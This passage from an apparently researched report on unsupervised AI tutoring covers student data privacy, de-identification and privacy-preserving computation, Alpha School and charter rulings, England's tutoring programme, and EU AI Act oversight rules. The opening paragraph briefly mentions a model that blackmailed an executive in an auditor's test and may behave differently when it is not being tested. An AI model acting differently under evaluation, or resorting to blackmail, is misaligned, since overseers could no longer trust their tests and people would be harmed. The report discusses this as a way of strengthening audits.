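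A tutor might likewise respond well to an auditor's invented message from a distressed child and badly to a real one. Nobody has shown this in a tutor, and blackmailing an executive is very different from teaching a child. Auditors could also make their tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. Still, the experiment revealed a weakness in a behavioural test that was not visible from behaviour alone, which is the best argument for inspecting internal activity as well.

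Tests are also a poor way to answer questions about one student. A tutor may raise average scores and still hold back a child who has understood the work. To explain why to her parents, the school needs a record of the tutor's estimate and the rule it applied, which designs such as Kadir's can already provide. The school does not need to understand the language model that generated the words.

Some kinds of interpretability are much harder to achieve than others. Developers can already build tutors whose estimates and rules people can read, at least for school mathematics, although these tutors lose some flexibility. Current methods cannot prove that a language model has no aim other than the student's learning. A school that required such proof would have to reject every tutor built on a language model, including those that taught adults well for an hour without supervision. The requirement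 is easier to defend for a tutor that would teach the same child for years, because the child could come to depend on its approval too slowly for a four-week trial to detect.

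## Can a tutor know a student well and keep the data private?

A tutor that teaches the same child for years builds up a record of about 2,000 messages per school year at three sessions a week. The record includes the mistakes she repeats, the hours she works, when she gives up, and perhaps something she typed about her parents' divorce. The tutor needs much of this to teach her well, and if no teacher watches the sessions, the company needs it to find out where the tutor fails.

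Students may hide their mistakes if they think other people will see them. In *The Third-Party Access Effect*, Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) asked 19 Japanese undergraduates how they would react if outside researchers received logs from their e-book system. Five expected to behave differently if the logs included their names. One would take fewer notes, to avoid showing "my lack of knowledge to others". When told that codes would replace their names, none expected to change how they used the system. The evidence is weak because the study was small and hypothetical, but the finding matters for tutors because they depend on students revealing what they don't know.

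Bibi Groot, chief impact officer of Eedi, the mathematics platform in the LearnLM trial, says Eedi gave the AI a detailed picture of each student "without passing any personally identifiable information to the AI". She said in Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) that the AI had information about the topics each student had covered in the previous 20 weeks, including those the student had struggled with. She said Eedi also knew what was coming next in the curriculum and whether the student watched the videos.

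The instructions printed in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* don't quite match that account. They include the student's year group, predicted quiz score, and a field for the student's first name, but no 20-week history. Eedi may have used the history to calculate the score, and may have filled the name field with an invented name. If it used real first names, LearnLM received some identifying information.

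A model can adjust its explanations if it is told that a Year 9 student will probably score 86%, without months of transcripts. But sending the prediction instead of the transcripts hides the student only from the company that supplies the model. Eedi still knows who she is, and it stored every message during the trial.

### Why removing names is not enough

Companies often remove names before they share conversations with researchers or auditors. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, looked for names left in 1,000 sessions from an American tutoring platform that had used Presidio, a common redaction tool from Microsoft. Presidio had missed 159 names, partly because students type carelessly. In the researchers' simulated examples, it recognised the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia".

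Presidio also removed a lot of mathematics. In 65% of the 4,648 messages it altered, it redacted at least one harmless item. In one message, it apparently redacted the digits after a decimal point as a driver's licence number. A reviewer looking for the tutor's mistakes would struggle to check a calculation with part of the answer missing.

Language models did better when their instructions explained that the text was mathematical. They scored at least 0.80, compared with 0.38 for Presidio, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed details and needless redactions. The counts are approximate because Zhou and colleagues never saw the original conversations. A language model inferred what the platform had removed, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

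Even a transcript with every name removed contains clues to the student's identity. Ito and colleagues examined e-book logs from 752 pupils at a Japanese secondary school, with codes in place of names. Knowing four times when a pupil was active, each accurate to the minute, was enough to single out 91.3% of the pupils. To name a pupil, an attacker would also have to know when that pupil had been working, perhaps from social media posts. Replacing exact times with dates almost eliminated the problem in three of the study's four datasets, but it failed to protect some students in the smallest, a university course of 51.

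A person's words can also identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, with the obvious identifiers removed. The agents searched the web, correctly identifying 226 users and misidentifying another 25, for $1 to $4 per person. The agents also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their use of AI, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

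The Hacker News users were easier to find than most people because they had linked their accounts to their real identities. Most children have published much less about themselves, so they would be harder for a stranger to identify. But a classmate who already knows about the broken wrist and the new stepfather might be able to identify the student from the transcript alone.

### What each method hides

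Several methods protect data in other ways, and they are not interchangeable. A school has to decide whom it wants to keep out.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local or school-run model | Conversations and student records | Outside AI companies | Anything on the school's machines, to staff with access or to an intruder |
| Federated learning | The raw records used for training | The company training the model | Changes to the model, which can reveal parts of the records |
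| Differential privacy | One student's contribution to a result | Anyone who sees the result | Patterns across many students |
| Secure multi-party computation | The student's messages | Each company running a server | Everything, if the companies combine what they hold |
| Homomorphic encryption | The student's messages | The company running the model | The readable conversation on the student's device |
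| Protected hardware | Messages while the model processes them | The owner of the machine | Whatever the software stores or sends elsewhere |

### Tutors that run on campus

The simplest way to keep the data private is to run the model on the student's device or the school's own machines, so that no conversation goes to an outside company. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes CourseChat, a tutor for six business courses at the University of Lethbridge in Canada that runs on two small AI computers. The student's browser keeps the recent conversation and sends it with each new question, so the servers need no lasting record of it. As a result, CourseChat cannot continue a conversation on another device or recall what confused a student last term.

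Running the model locally also limits its quality. CourseChat uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Three larger models took 1.75 to 3.36 times as long to finish an answer, and the team would accept only 30% longer. Two other models were fast enough, but the team had not shown that they taught better. In an audit of ten questions chosen to diagnose faults, the course materials fully supported only three of CourseChat's replies. Two replies contradicted the materials, one was partly right, and for the other four questions CourseChat missed a relevant passage in the materials.

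Students can practice with 435 stored questions with prepared answers and hints, which need no language model during the session. Instructors had not yet reviewed them. Shapiro and Lindemann don't claim that CourseChat complies with privacy law, costs less than a cloud service or improves learning. The university also gives students access to Copilot and Gemini, and many use ChatGPT, so CourseChat protects only the questions students choose to ask it.

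The loss of quality is more serious in harder subjects. In *From 50% to Mastery in 3 Days*, two models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card at first struggled with a graduate mathematics exam. Extra guidance raised the newer model's score to 90%, but it required about ten times as much text processing, and the resulting delay remained a problem. The older model never scored above 65%. The Peking University team simulated a local installation by running both models through an online service, so it did not measure how long a student would wait on campus hardware.

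A university can run a much larger model if it buys a bigger server. *Adaptive Learning with a Local LLM + RAG* (2026) describes a tutor that runs a compressed version of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on a machine with two professional graphics cards. The tutor stores students' histories locally and uses Bayesian knowledge tracing to set the difficulty of its explanations. In a pilot, success on quizzes and assignments rose from 65% to 80%. This is weak evidence of learning because the project's account describes no random assignment, so students could have improved for other reasons.

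Local AI keeps the record away from an outside AI company. The project's developers argue that it removes the conflict between personalisation and privacy altogether, but the university still has the record. Its administrators may be able to read it, and a thief who gets into the server can copy it.

Schools already know this danger from ordinary student records. In December 2024 an attacker used a stolen login to enter a support portal at PowerSchool, whose software stores records for schools across North America. The breach did not involve an AI tutor. The stolen data reportedly covered about 60 million students and included names, addresses, birth dates and, for some, Social Security numbers or medical details. PowerSchool paid a ransom to have the data deleted, but the following May extortionists used the same data to threaten individual school districts. Advanced encryption may do little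 against an intruder with a valid login, but the attacker could not have taken records that schools had already deleted.

### Learning from many students at once

Federated learning lets a company improve its tutor using the records of many schools without collecting them. Suppose 100 schools want a model that predicts which mistakes a student will make next with fractions. The company sends each school a copy of the model, and the school trains it on its own records. The school returns only the changes in the model's numbers, and the company averages the changes from all 100 schools.

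The model changes that schools send to the company in federated learning can still reveal parts of student records, especially if a school has few students. Developers can add random noise to the changes, or combine them in encrypted form so that the company sees only the average. Each school also needs machines that can train a model, and faults are harder to trace because nobody can look at all the data together. Federated learning protects records during training, but it doesn't protect the questions a student later types into a model on the company's servers.

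Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one student from a result. Ito and colleagues say that a conclusion should not depend meaningfully on whether any one person took part. Mathematically, changing one student's answer may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy.

Suppose a tutor asks the 1,000 students in a school whether they have felt unsafe at home this month. Software on each student's device sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. So a student whose true answer is yes sends "yes" with probability 3/4, and one whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. The first probability is three times the second, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

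If 40% of the answers received are "yes", the school can work out the true share, *t*:

0.40 = 0.75*t* + 0.25(1 − *t*)

The right-hand side simplifies to 0.25 + 0.5*t*, so *t* = 0.30. The school learns that about 300 of its students have felt unsafe at home, which is a good reason to hire another counsellor. On average, the answers would break down like this:

| | Device sent "yes" | Device sent "no" | Total |
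|---|---|---|---|
| True answer is yes | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| True answer is no | 175 | 525 | 700 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The school still cannot tell which students need help. If the counsellor called in all 400 students whose devices sent "yes", 175 of them would not have the problem, and 75 students who do have it would be left out. This uncertainty protects students who are afraid to answer, but it also prevents adults who want to help from finding them.

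The estimate works only for large groups. For 1,000 students, its margin of error is about 5 percentage points. For a class of 30, the margin is about 31 points, so if the estimate is 30%, the true figure could be anywhere from almost nobody to more than half the class.

Asking the same question repeatedly also weakens the protection. If the tutor asks ten times and the device randomizes each answer independently, the factor of 3 can grow to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A teacher could then identify most of the affected students by seeing whose devices sent "yes" most often.

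An organisation could instead collect the true answers and add noise only to the published total. With the same ε, the total would typically be wrong by about one student, compared with roughly 27 when each device adds its own noise. But students would have to trust the organisation with their answers.

A company can use either version to learn that students in many schools get stuck on the same lesson. The tutor still needs its own record of each student, because it could not teach if a quarter of the answers it received were reversed.

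### Running a model on messages that nobody else can read

Secure multi-party computation splits data among several computers so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose a student's score is 7. Her device picks a random number below 100, say 62, and sends it to one server. It sends 45 to another, because 62 + 45 = 107, which leaves 7 after dropping the hundreds. Neither server can work out the score from its own number. If another student's score of 5 is split into 81 and 24, each server can add its two numbers without revealing either score. The first gets 143, or 43 without the hundreds, and the second gets 69. These add up to 112, which leaves 12, the sum of the two scores.

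Addition is easy, but a language model also performs billions of multiplications and more complicated steps, which require the servers to keep exchanging messages. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to secure AI services, reports that PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, needed about five minutes for each token (a word or part of a word). At that speed, a 40-token hint would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

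Newer systems are faster but still much too slow. *FuseFSS* (2026) reduced every type of overhead it measured by 16% to 26% compared with the best earlier system of its type, but it did so on BERT-large, a model that can classify a passage but does not write replies as a chatbot does. Privacy also depends on the companies that run the servers not combining their shares.

Secure multi-party computation has had at least one real use in education, though not in tutoring. In 2015, statisticians in Estonia used it to link about half a million education records with ten million tax records, to study whether students who work take longer to graduate. The statisticians could wait for their results, but a tutor has to respond while the student is working on a problem.

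With homomorphic encryption, one server can do the whole calculation. The student's device encrypts the question, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the student's device decrypts the result. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B this way on a single graphics processor, with an input of 128 tokens. CourseChat uses a model of the same family and size, so encrypted tutoring is at least technically possible.

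The difficulty is again speed rather than quality. *MOAI* (2026) found that the small errors encryption introduces hardly affected the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, although the test used inputs of only eight tokens. *Cachemir* (2026) adapts a standard shortcut so that a model working on encrypted text can reuse earlier calculations instead of repeating them for each new word. But *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a time of about ten minutes for a graphics processor to run BERT-base, a smaller model, once on 128 encrypted tokens. At that rate, one processor could screen about 48 short passages for signs of distress in an eight-hour night.

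Protected hardware is the only one of the three that is fast enough for live tutoring. The processor keeps the model and the conversation in an area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read. It can also produce a signed statement of which software is running, which a school's computer can check before sending anything. The model works on readable text inside this area, so the extra cost is small:

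- *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% in the amount of text that NVIDIA's H100 processors could handle.
- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 1% to 3% on the newer B200, but 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, so an independent test would be useful.
- *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the cost is higher when inputs are short and the model handles few of them at once, which is likely at a small school.

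The school must trust the chip's manufacturer and the software inside the protected area. If that software saves every conversation to an ordinary database, the hardware protects very little. These tests used general language models and did not involve students.

Encrypted or protected conversations are also harder to audit. A company could run a checking program inside the protected area and have it release only the number of suspicious replies, with a little noise added. But MagicSchool's evaluators at first raised mostly false alarms, so an auditor might learn little from the count alone. Someone would eventually need to read a few conversations, with permission and a record of who opened them.

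### What the law requires

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services that collect data from children under 13. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers education records at schools that receive federal money. Zhou and colleagues explain that a school may share records as "de-identified" only if there is no reasonable basis to believe that the remaining information could identify a student. Cheap AI agents that can recognise people from their writing make that standard harder to meet.

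The Federal Trade Commission tightened the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies must get separate parental consent before giving a child's data to another company for purposes not integral to the service, which the commission says include training AI. They may not keep the data indefinitely. Schools can often consent on parents' behalf, but only for educational uses. COPPA does not cover 14-year-olds, who depend on FERPA and state law for protection.

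The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people of all ages. A company may collect only the data it needs for its stated purpose, and must assess the risks before it begins any high-risk use. If an online service relies on consent, a parent must give it for a child under 16, though member states can lower that age to 13. If a company replaces a student's name with a code but can still connect the code to the student, the law still applies to the record.

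### Does a tutor need more privacy if it works alone?

Most of these duties are the same whether or not a teacher supervises the tutor. The National Student Support Accelerator recommends that schools have data agreements in place and train human tutors to protect personal information before introducing any AI tutoring tool. Supervision can reduce privacy because another person reads the chat. In the LearnLM trial, a human tutor saw every message a student sent to the AI. A child using a model alone on her own laptop may have more privacy than one whose teacher follows the chat on a dashboard.

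Autonomy arguably still increases the risk to privacy. A tutor without a supervisor might teach far more children, so a single data theft could expose far more records. The company would also have a stronger reason to keep conversations, since it could no longer rely on a teacher to report mistakes. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, which might include moving a student to a lower set but would hardly include choosing the next fraction problem.

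These are reasons for stricter limits on what a company keeps, but they don't show that autonomous tutoring has to wait for faster encryption. StudentBench's AI tutors taught adults for an hour using one test and the conversation. For longer teaching, a tutor could keep 200 skill estimates and delete the 2,000 messages behind them after a month. It would lose some detail, such as how a student misreads "5 times more", but it could still choose suitable problems. So every tutor has to protect students' privacy, and the advanced methods are one of several ways to do it.

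They would help most with auditing, where a company wants to search millions of children's conversations for rare failures without letting its staff read them. They cannot help with a child who says she is being hurt at home, because the tutor has to tell a person who she is to protect her. The school has to decide in advance who that person will be and explain this to its students before they start typing.

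## Where do schools and laws allow AI teaching without a teacher?

Few laws require a teacher to supervise AI tutoring, but schools that leave most academic teaching to software still employ adults to run the school day and deal with problems. Home is where students are most likely to work with only an AI tutor.

### At home

Parents can buy a child an AI tutor without permission from a school or government. In England, they can let it do most of the teaching, because parents who educate a child at home don't need a teaching qualification. The law makes parents responsible for providing a suitable education, so if the tutor taught badly, the local authority would raise the problem with them, not the company.

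Some products give parents limited oversight. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced controls that let a parent link a teenager's ChatGPT account to their own and block its use at certain hours. If the software detects signs that the teenager may be at risk of self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parent. Parents can't read the conversations, so the controls may help in an emergency but won't help parents notice if ChatGPT explains fractions badly. The controls work only if the family sets them up.

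There is little evidence about leaving a child alone with an AI tutor at home. StudentBench tested adults, Harvard undergraduates used PS2 Pal at home, and the young children who ignored an AI reading tutor were in schools and after-school programmes.

### Schools that replace teachers with guides

Alpha School, an American private school chain charging up to $75,000 a year, comes closest to removing the teacher. CBS News' *This teacherless school says AI can teach students in 2 hours* describes its Chicago campus, where students spend about two hours a day on core subjects with an app called TimeBack. Adults whom Alpha calls guides motivate students but do not teach academic subjects. If a student gets stuck, the guide first sends them back to the problem and the software's hints.

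Alpha also employs subject specialists around the world who build the curriculum, review students' data every day and, as a last resort, hold coaching calls with students. Alpha has taken the teacher out of the classroom but kept a good deal of human oversight, so its software is not fully autonomous by the definition used for tutors that work alone.

Alpha is also a poor test of tutors built on language models. In a press release about a new campus in Charlotte, Alpha School (2026) says students learn with "an AI tutor". But the dean of parents in Chicago told CBS News that students are "not interacting with chatbots" and that the AI does not decide what they learn. Alpha says TimeBack returns to earlier concepts when a student keeps making the same kind of mistake. This resembles the outer loop of a scripted tutoring system.

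Alpha School claims that its students learn twice as much as their peers and score in the top 1% nationally, but most of the support for these claims comes from the company. On its website, Alpha says its principal gave the chain's test results to two chatbots, one of which placed the chain's average "well beyond the 99th percentile". Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, who has visited Alpha's campuses, told CBS News that there was "no clear externally validated evidence" for the results.

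Alpha's central promise is that students will learn twice as fast, but most don't do so in both maths and reading. Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*, summarises internal data that The New York Times obtained. Only 42% of students met the goal in both subjects, and about half of those up to eighth grade missed it in maths. Among students who had started at or below the national midpoint in maths, and so most needed to catch up, 37% met the goal by winter. A student could miss such a high target and still learn faster than average, so these figures don't show that Alpha teaches badly.

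High scores at Alpha would be hard to interpret because the school chooses its students, and the children it chooses might do well at many schools. In *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, Dan Meyer lists what Alpha looks for: engaged parents, a child who wants to attend, a "typical range of ability and independence", and no history of suspension or expulsion. Meyer works for Amplify, a company that sells school curricula, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

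Kelly Miller and Greg Kestin, who worked on the Harvard physics trial that found large gains from an AI tutor, have mixed views of Alpha. Miller told Scientific American that its approach was "better than what currently exists in K–12", but she uses AI for basic material so that she can spend her own time with students on harder work. Without a relationship with students, she asked, "what's the point?" Kestin warned that students who learn and take tests under similar conditions can develop "brittle knowledge", which they cannot apply elsewhere.

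### When the public pays

A private school needs little permission to teach with AI instead of teachers, but a charter school, which is publicly funded and independently run, needs a state's approval. ProPublica's *Texas Rejected an AI-Driven School’s Bid to Open a Charter*, part of a joint investigation with The Texas Tribune, found that at least nine states had rejected Alpha's charter applications and only Arizona had approved one. The reporters examined applications in six states, and officials in all six worried about software replacing certified teachers. Many also doubted that two hours of lessons a day was enough, or that the courses covered the state's curriculum.

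Officials also pointed out that Alpha had tested its model mainly on children from wealthy families. The Arizona school, Unbound Academy, offers some evidence about other children. It opened in autumn 2025, charges no fees and cannot select students as Alpha does. Meyer compared the share of its students who reached the state's standard with the targets in its application:

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
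| Expected starting level of its students | 34% | 40% |
| Target for the first year | 60% | 65% |
| Result | 10% | 28% |
| Arizona average | 34% | 42% |

These are preliminary results from one school in its first year, and its students may have started further behind than expected. By the school's own account, they learned 2.8 times faster than the national average on a different test. Both could be true, since students who start far behind can improve quickly and still miss the standard. According to Jacobs, who writes a blog about education, Unbound is a virtual school whose students see their teachers on a screen, so, unlike at Alpha's campuses, no guide sits beside a child who stops working.

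Alpha also told Texas officials that its platform had raised the pass rate at a struggling charter school in Austin to between 50% and 60%. But the Texas Tribune's *Alpha School eligible for Texas voucher money despite rejected charter bid* (2026) reports that, in the state's published results, the pass rate rose only from 19% to 21%, and the share of students working at grade level fell from 10% to zero. The school already faced closure, so the software may not have caused the poor results.

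Texas's education board rejected the charter in 2025, but the state then began paying for some children to attend Alpha through its new voucher programme, which helps families pay for private schools. A different agency runs the programme and checks only whether a school operates in Texas, is accredited, has been open for two years and gives annual standardised tests. Most of Alpha's Texas campuses qualified without having to show that their teaching worked or that a teacher would be present.

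Existing public schools can also buy the software. Arshad reports that more than 2,600 public school students in Texas and South Carolina now use it. Houston is trying it in two schools, and the superintendent said that students there spent more time on the apps than planned and lost time for other activities.

### England's national programme

The UK government plans to offer AI tutoring in England on a much larger scale, but alongside teachers. In January 2026, its *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* announced that the tools would reach schools by the end of 2027. In April, its *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* specified that the tools would cover English, maths, science and modern languages for pupils in Years 9 and 10, aged 13 to 15. Up to eight companies would receive £300,000 each and begin testing "under teacher supervision"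 in the summer of 2026, with national use of the successful tools from 2027. In June, Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* reported that the government had selected six British companies.

The 450,000 pupils a year are those who could benefit from the tools, not those who have used them. It is also unclear what supervision will involve once testing ends. Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, promised that the tools would never replace "the human connection that only great teachers can provide", according to The Independent's *AI tutoring to be introduced across UK schools*. That promise rules out replacing teachers in general, but a pupil could still use an AI tutor for an hour without anyone reading the chat. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that human tutors feared a lack of oversight and risks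 to children's safety.

The government's case for the programme relies partly on research into human tutors. It cited a finding from the Education Endowment Foundation, a research charity, that one-to-one tuition speeds up learning by about five months. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, points out that adults gave the tuition in those studies. Becky Francis, the charity's chief executive, said that "the evidence on AI provision is in its infancy".

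In a National Education Union survey of its members in English state schools, 14% supported AI tutoring, 49% opposed it and 36% had no opinion. Kenney reports in *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* that opponents worried it would weaken pupils' relationships with teachers and that disadvantaged pupils needed help in person. Some saw AI tutoring as a way to avoid funding schools properly. The same survey found that 76% of teachers used AI in their own work, so the opposition to AI tutoring is not a general dislike of the technology.

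Better evidence may arrive before the tools do. The Education Endowment Foundation is working with the government on up to 100 rapid evaluations of educational technology, followed by randomised trials. It has also opened a £2.5 million fund to study how AI affects pupils' learning, including whether pupils let AI do their thinking, according to Kenney (2026), in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*. A government-funded pilot that reported in September shows why this evidence is needed. Many companies made claims for their products that were mostly "impossible to substantiate", according to Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*.

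Israel plans to use AI to teach English in 180 secondary schools, according to the Ámbito opinion column *La educación personalizada dejó de ser un privilegio*. About 40% of the country's English teachers have no specific training in the subject. These teachers can keep a class working but may not notice when the software gets the grammar wrong. Greece is preparing to pilot an AI assistant for students, which Dnews' *EduAI* describes as an addition to teachers' work.

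### What England expects of the software

The companies in England's programme must meet the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026. For other suppliers, the standards are guidance. They cover several of the problems that trials have found:

- A tutor should start with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt.
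- It should record when students ask it to do the work for them, and report this to teachers.
- It should not use "I think" or a name that suggests a person, except in short role-play exercises such as language practice.
- It should log every message, and alert a "local supervisor" if a student seeks harmful content or reveals a possible safeguarding problem (a risk of abuse, neglect or other harm).

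The first of these would have ruled out the ordinary version of GPT-4 that lowered exam scores in Turkey. The third would rule out having the AI write under a human name, as it did in the LearnLM trial, although that trial took place before the update.

The standards do not require anyone to approve messages or watch lessons live. But the AI tutor must be able to alert a supervisor, so a school that follows the standards needs at least one person on call. In effect, the tutor may teach alone most of the time, with an adult handling the exceptions.

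### Which tutors the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. In education, these are deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what students have learned, judging what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. Evaluating learning is covered including when the results are used "to steer the learning process", which could describe much of what an AI tutor does.

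| What a school uses the software for | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Marking an exam that counts towards a final grade | High-risk |
| Deciding which level of course a student may take | High-risk |
| Estimating what a student knows and choosing the next problem | Arguably high-risk |
| Answering questions without assessing the student | Probably not high-risk |

An ordinary practice tutor usually falls in the third row, and lawyers could argue either way. According to the Act's preamble, these systems are high-risk because they may determine the course of a person's education and working life. One fractions problem will not do that, but the wording of the category has no exception for small decisions, and thousands of them could leave a student a year behind.

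A company can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. But systems that profile people don't qualify, and a learner model built from months of a student's answers may well count as a profile. The high-risk category covers only educational institutions, so the same tutor might be high-risk when a school assigns it but not when a parent buys it.

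If a tutor is high-risk, Article 14 requires its developer to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Under Article 26, a school must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

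Article 14 does not require a teacher to approve each message. The oversight has to match the system's risk and autonomy, so a person on call with a dashboard might be enough for a practice tutor. It is less clear whether reading transcripts the next day would be enough. A school could argue that this counts as oversight because the system is in use all year, but nobody could have stopped a particular lesson while it was happening. A tutor that nobody could interrupt at all would break the rule, however reliable it was.

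These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even a tutor outside the high-risk category must make clear to students that they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious.

### Whether a tutor may judge frustration

Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in EU schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. This looks like a serious problem for AI tutors, because good tutors notice when a student is frustrated. In the LearnLM trial, human tutors often changed the AI's messages because a student seemed frustrated.

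The ban probably does not cover the words a student types. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning physical or behavioural characteristics such as a person's face, voice or way of moving. The European Commission's guidelines apply the same limit to the ban, so a tutor may infer from "this is stupid, I give up" that a student is frustrated. But the guidelines treat typing rhythm as biometric, so a tutor that inferred frustration from how hard or unevenly the student typed would break the law. So would one that used a webcam to detect boredom or tone of voice to detect anxiety.

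The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, which could read the ban more broadly because its wording refers to inferring emotions and does not mention biometric data. Under the Commission's reading, an AI tutor may infer a student's emotions only from their words, while a teacher in the room can also see the student's face. The safety exception might allow software to watch for signs of acute distress, but probably not for signs of boredom.

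### Laws that require a human instructor

The United States has no national law requiring a human teacher. In July 2025, the Department of Education told schools in a letter that they could spend federal grants on AI, including AI tutoring, if they followed existing rules. Its first principle for responsible use is that AI should be "educator-led", but this guidance is about grants and doesn't stop a private school from replacing its teachers. Two months later, Arshad reports, Education Secretary Linda McMahon visited an Alpha school in Austin and said that nothing in education had excited her so much for a long time.

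Illinois has gone further, though only for community colleges, which offer two-year degrees and job training. A law passed in 2025 requires a qualified person to teach each course and bars these colleges from using AI as the sole source of instruction. Instructors may still use AI to support their teaching.

The law protects instructors' jobs more directly than it protects students from a bad tutor. A college could comply by employing a lecturer and giving students an AI tutor whose messages the lecturer never reads. The law also covers adults, for whom the evidence in favour of unsupervised tutoring is strongest, but not eight-year-olds, for whom it is weakest. Requiring a lecturer still has benefits, because it gives students someone to complain to and a reason to turn up. But the law makes no exception for an AI tutor that proves as good as a lecturer, so colleges would still need a lecturer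 however reliable or interpretable AI tutors became.

### Who answers for a missed warning

Suppose a 13-year-old tells an AI tutor on a Sunday evening that she is afraid to go home. A teacher who read the message would have to act. When no adult is present, the company that should have detected the message and the school that should have responded share responsibility.

In England, every school must appoint a senior member of staff as its designated safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection and cannot delegate that responsibility to anyone else, including a software supplier. The UK government (2025) tells staff in its AI training materials to follow their usual safeguarding guidance when they use AI. Under the product standards, the supplier must confirm the safeguarding lead's contact details before a school can switch the tutor on, and must send high-risk alerts within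 an agreed time.

The weak points are the hours when staff are available and the reliability of the detector. The safeguarding guidance expects the lead or a deputy to be available during school hours in term time, which does not cover a Sunday evening. A school that lets pupils use the tutor at home has to decide who receives alerts at weekends, or tell pupils plainly that nobody will. If the school ignores an alert, it is clearly at fault. If the software never raises one, staff would not have known about the problem, and an inquiry would have to ask whether the company tested the detector properly and whether the school was careless to rely on it.

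American law has a similar gap. State laws require teachers, and in some states every adult, to report suspected child abuse. Software has no such duty, so a school that replaces a teacher with an AI tutor loses someone who must report it. Alpha's guides can at least notice when a child is crying. In the Los Angeles Times' *No homework, textbooks or teachers* (2026), experts said that young students need a trained adult in the room, but only about a third of Alpha's guides have a background in education, according to an analysis that CBS News cites.

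A family could also sue the company. New EU rules on defective products cover software and medically recognised harm to mental health, and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. The family would generally have to show that the tutor was defective and that the defect caused the harm. They would need the transcript to do this, but a company that deletes transcripts after a month to protect children's privacy may no longer have it.
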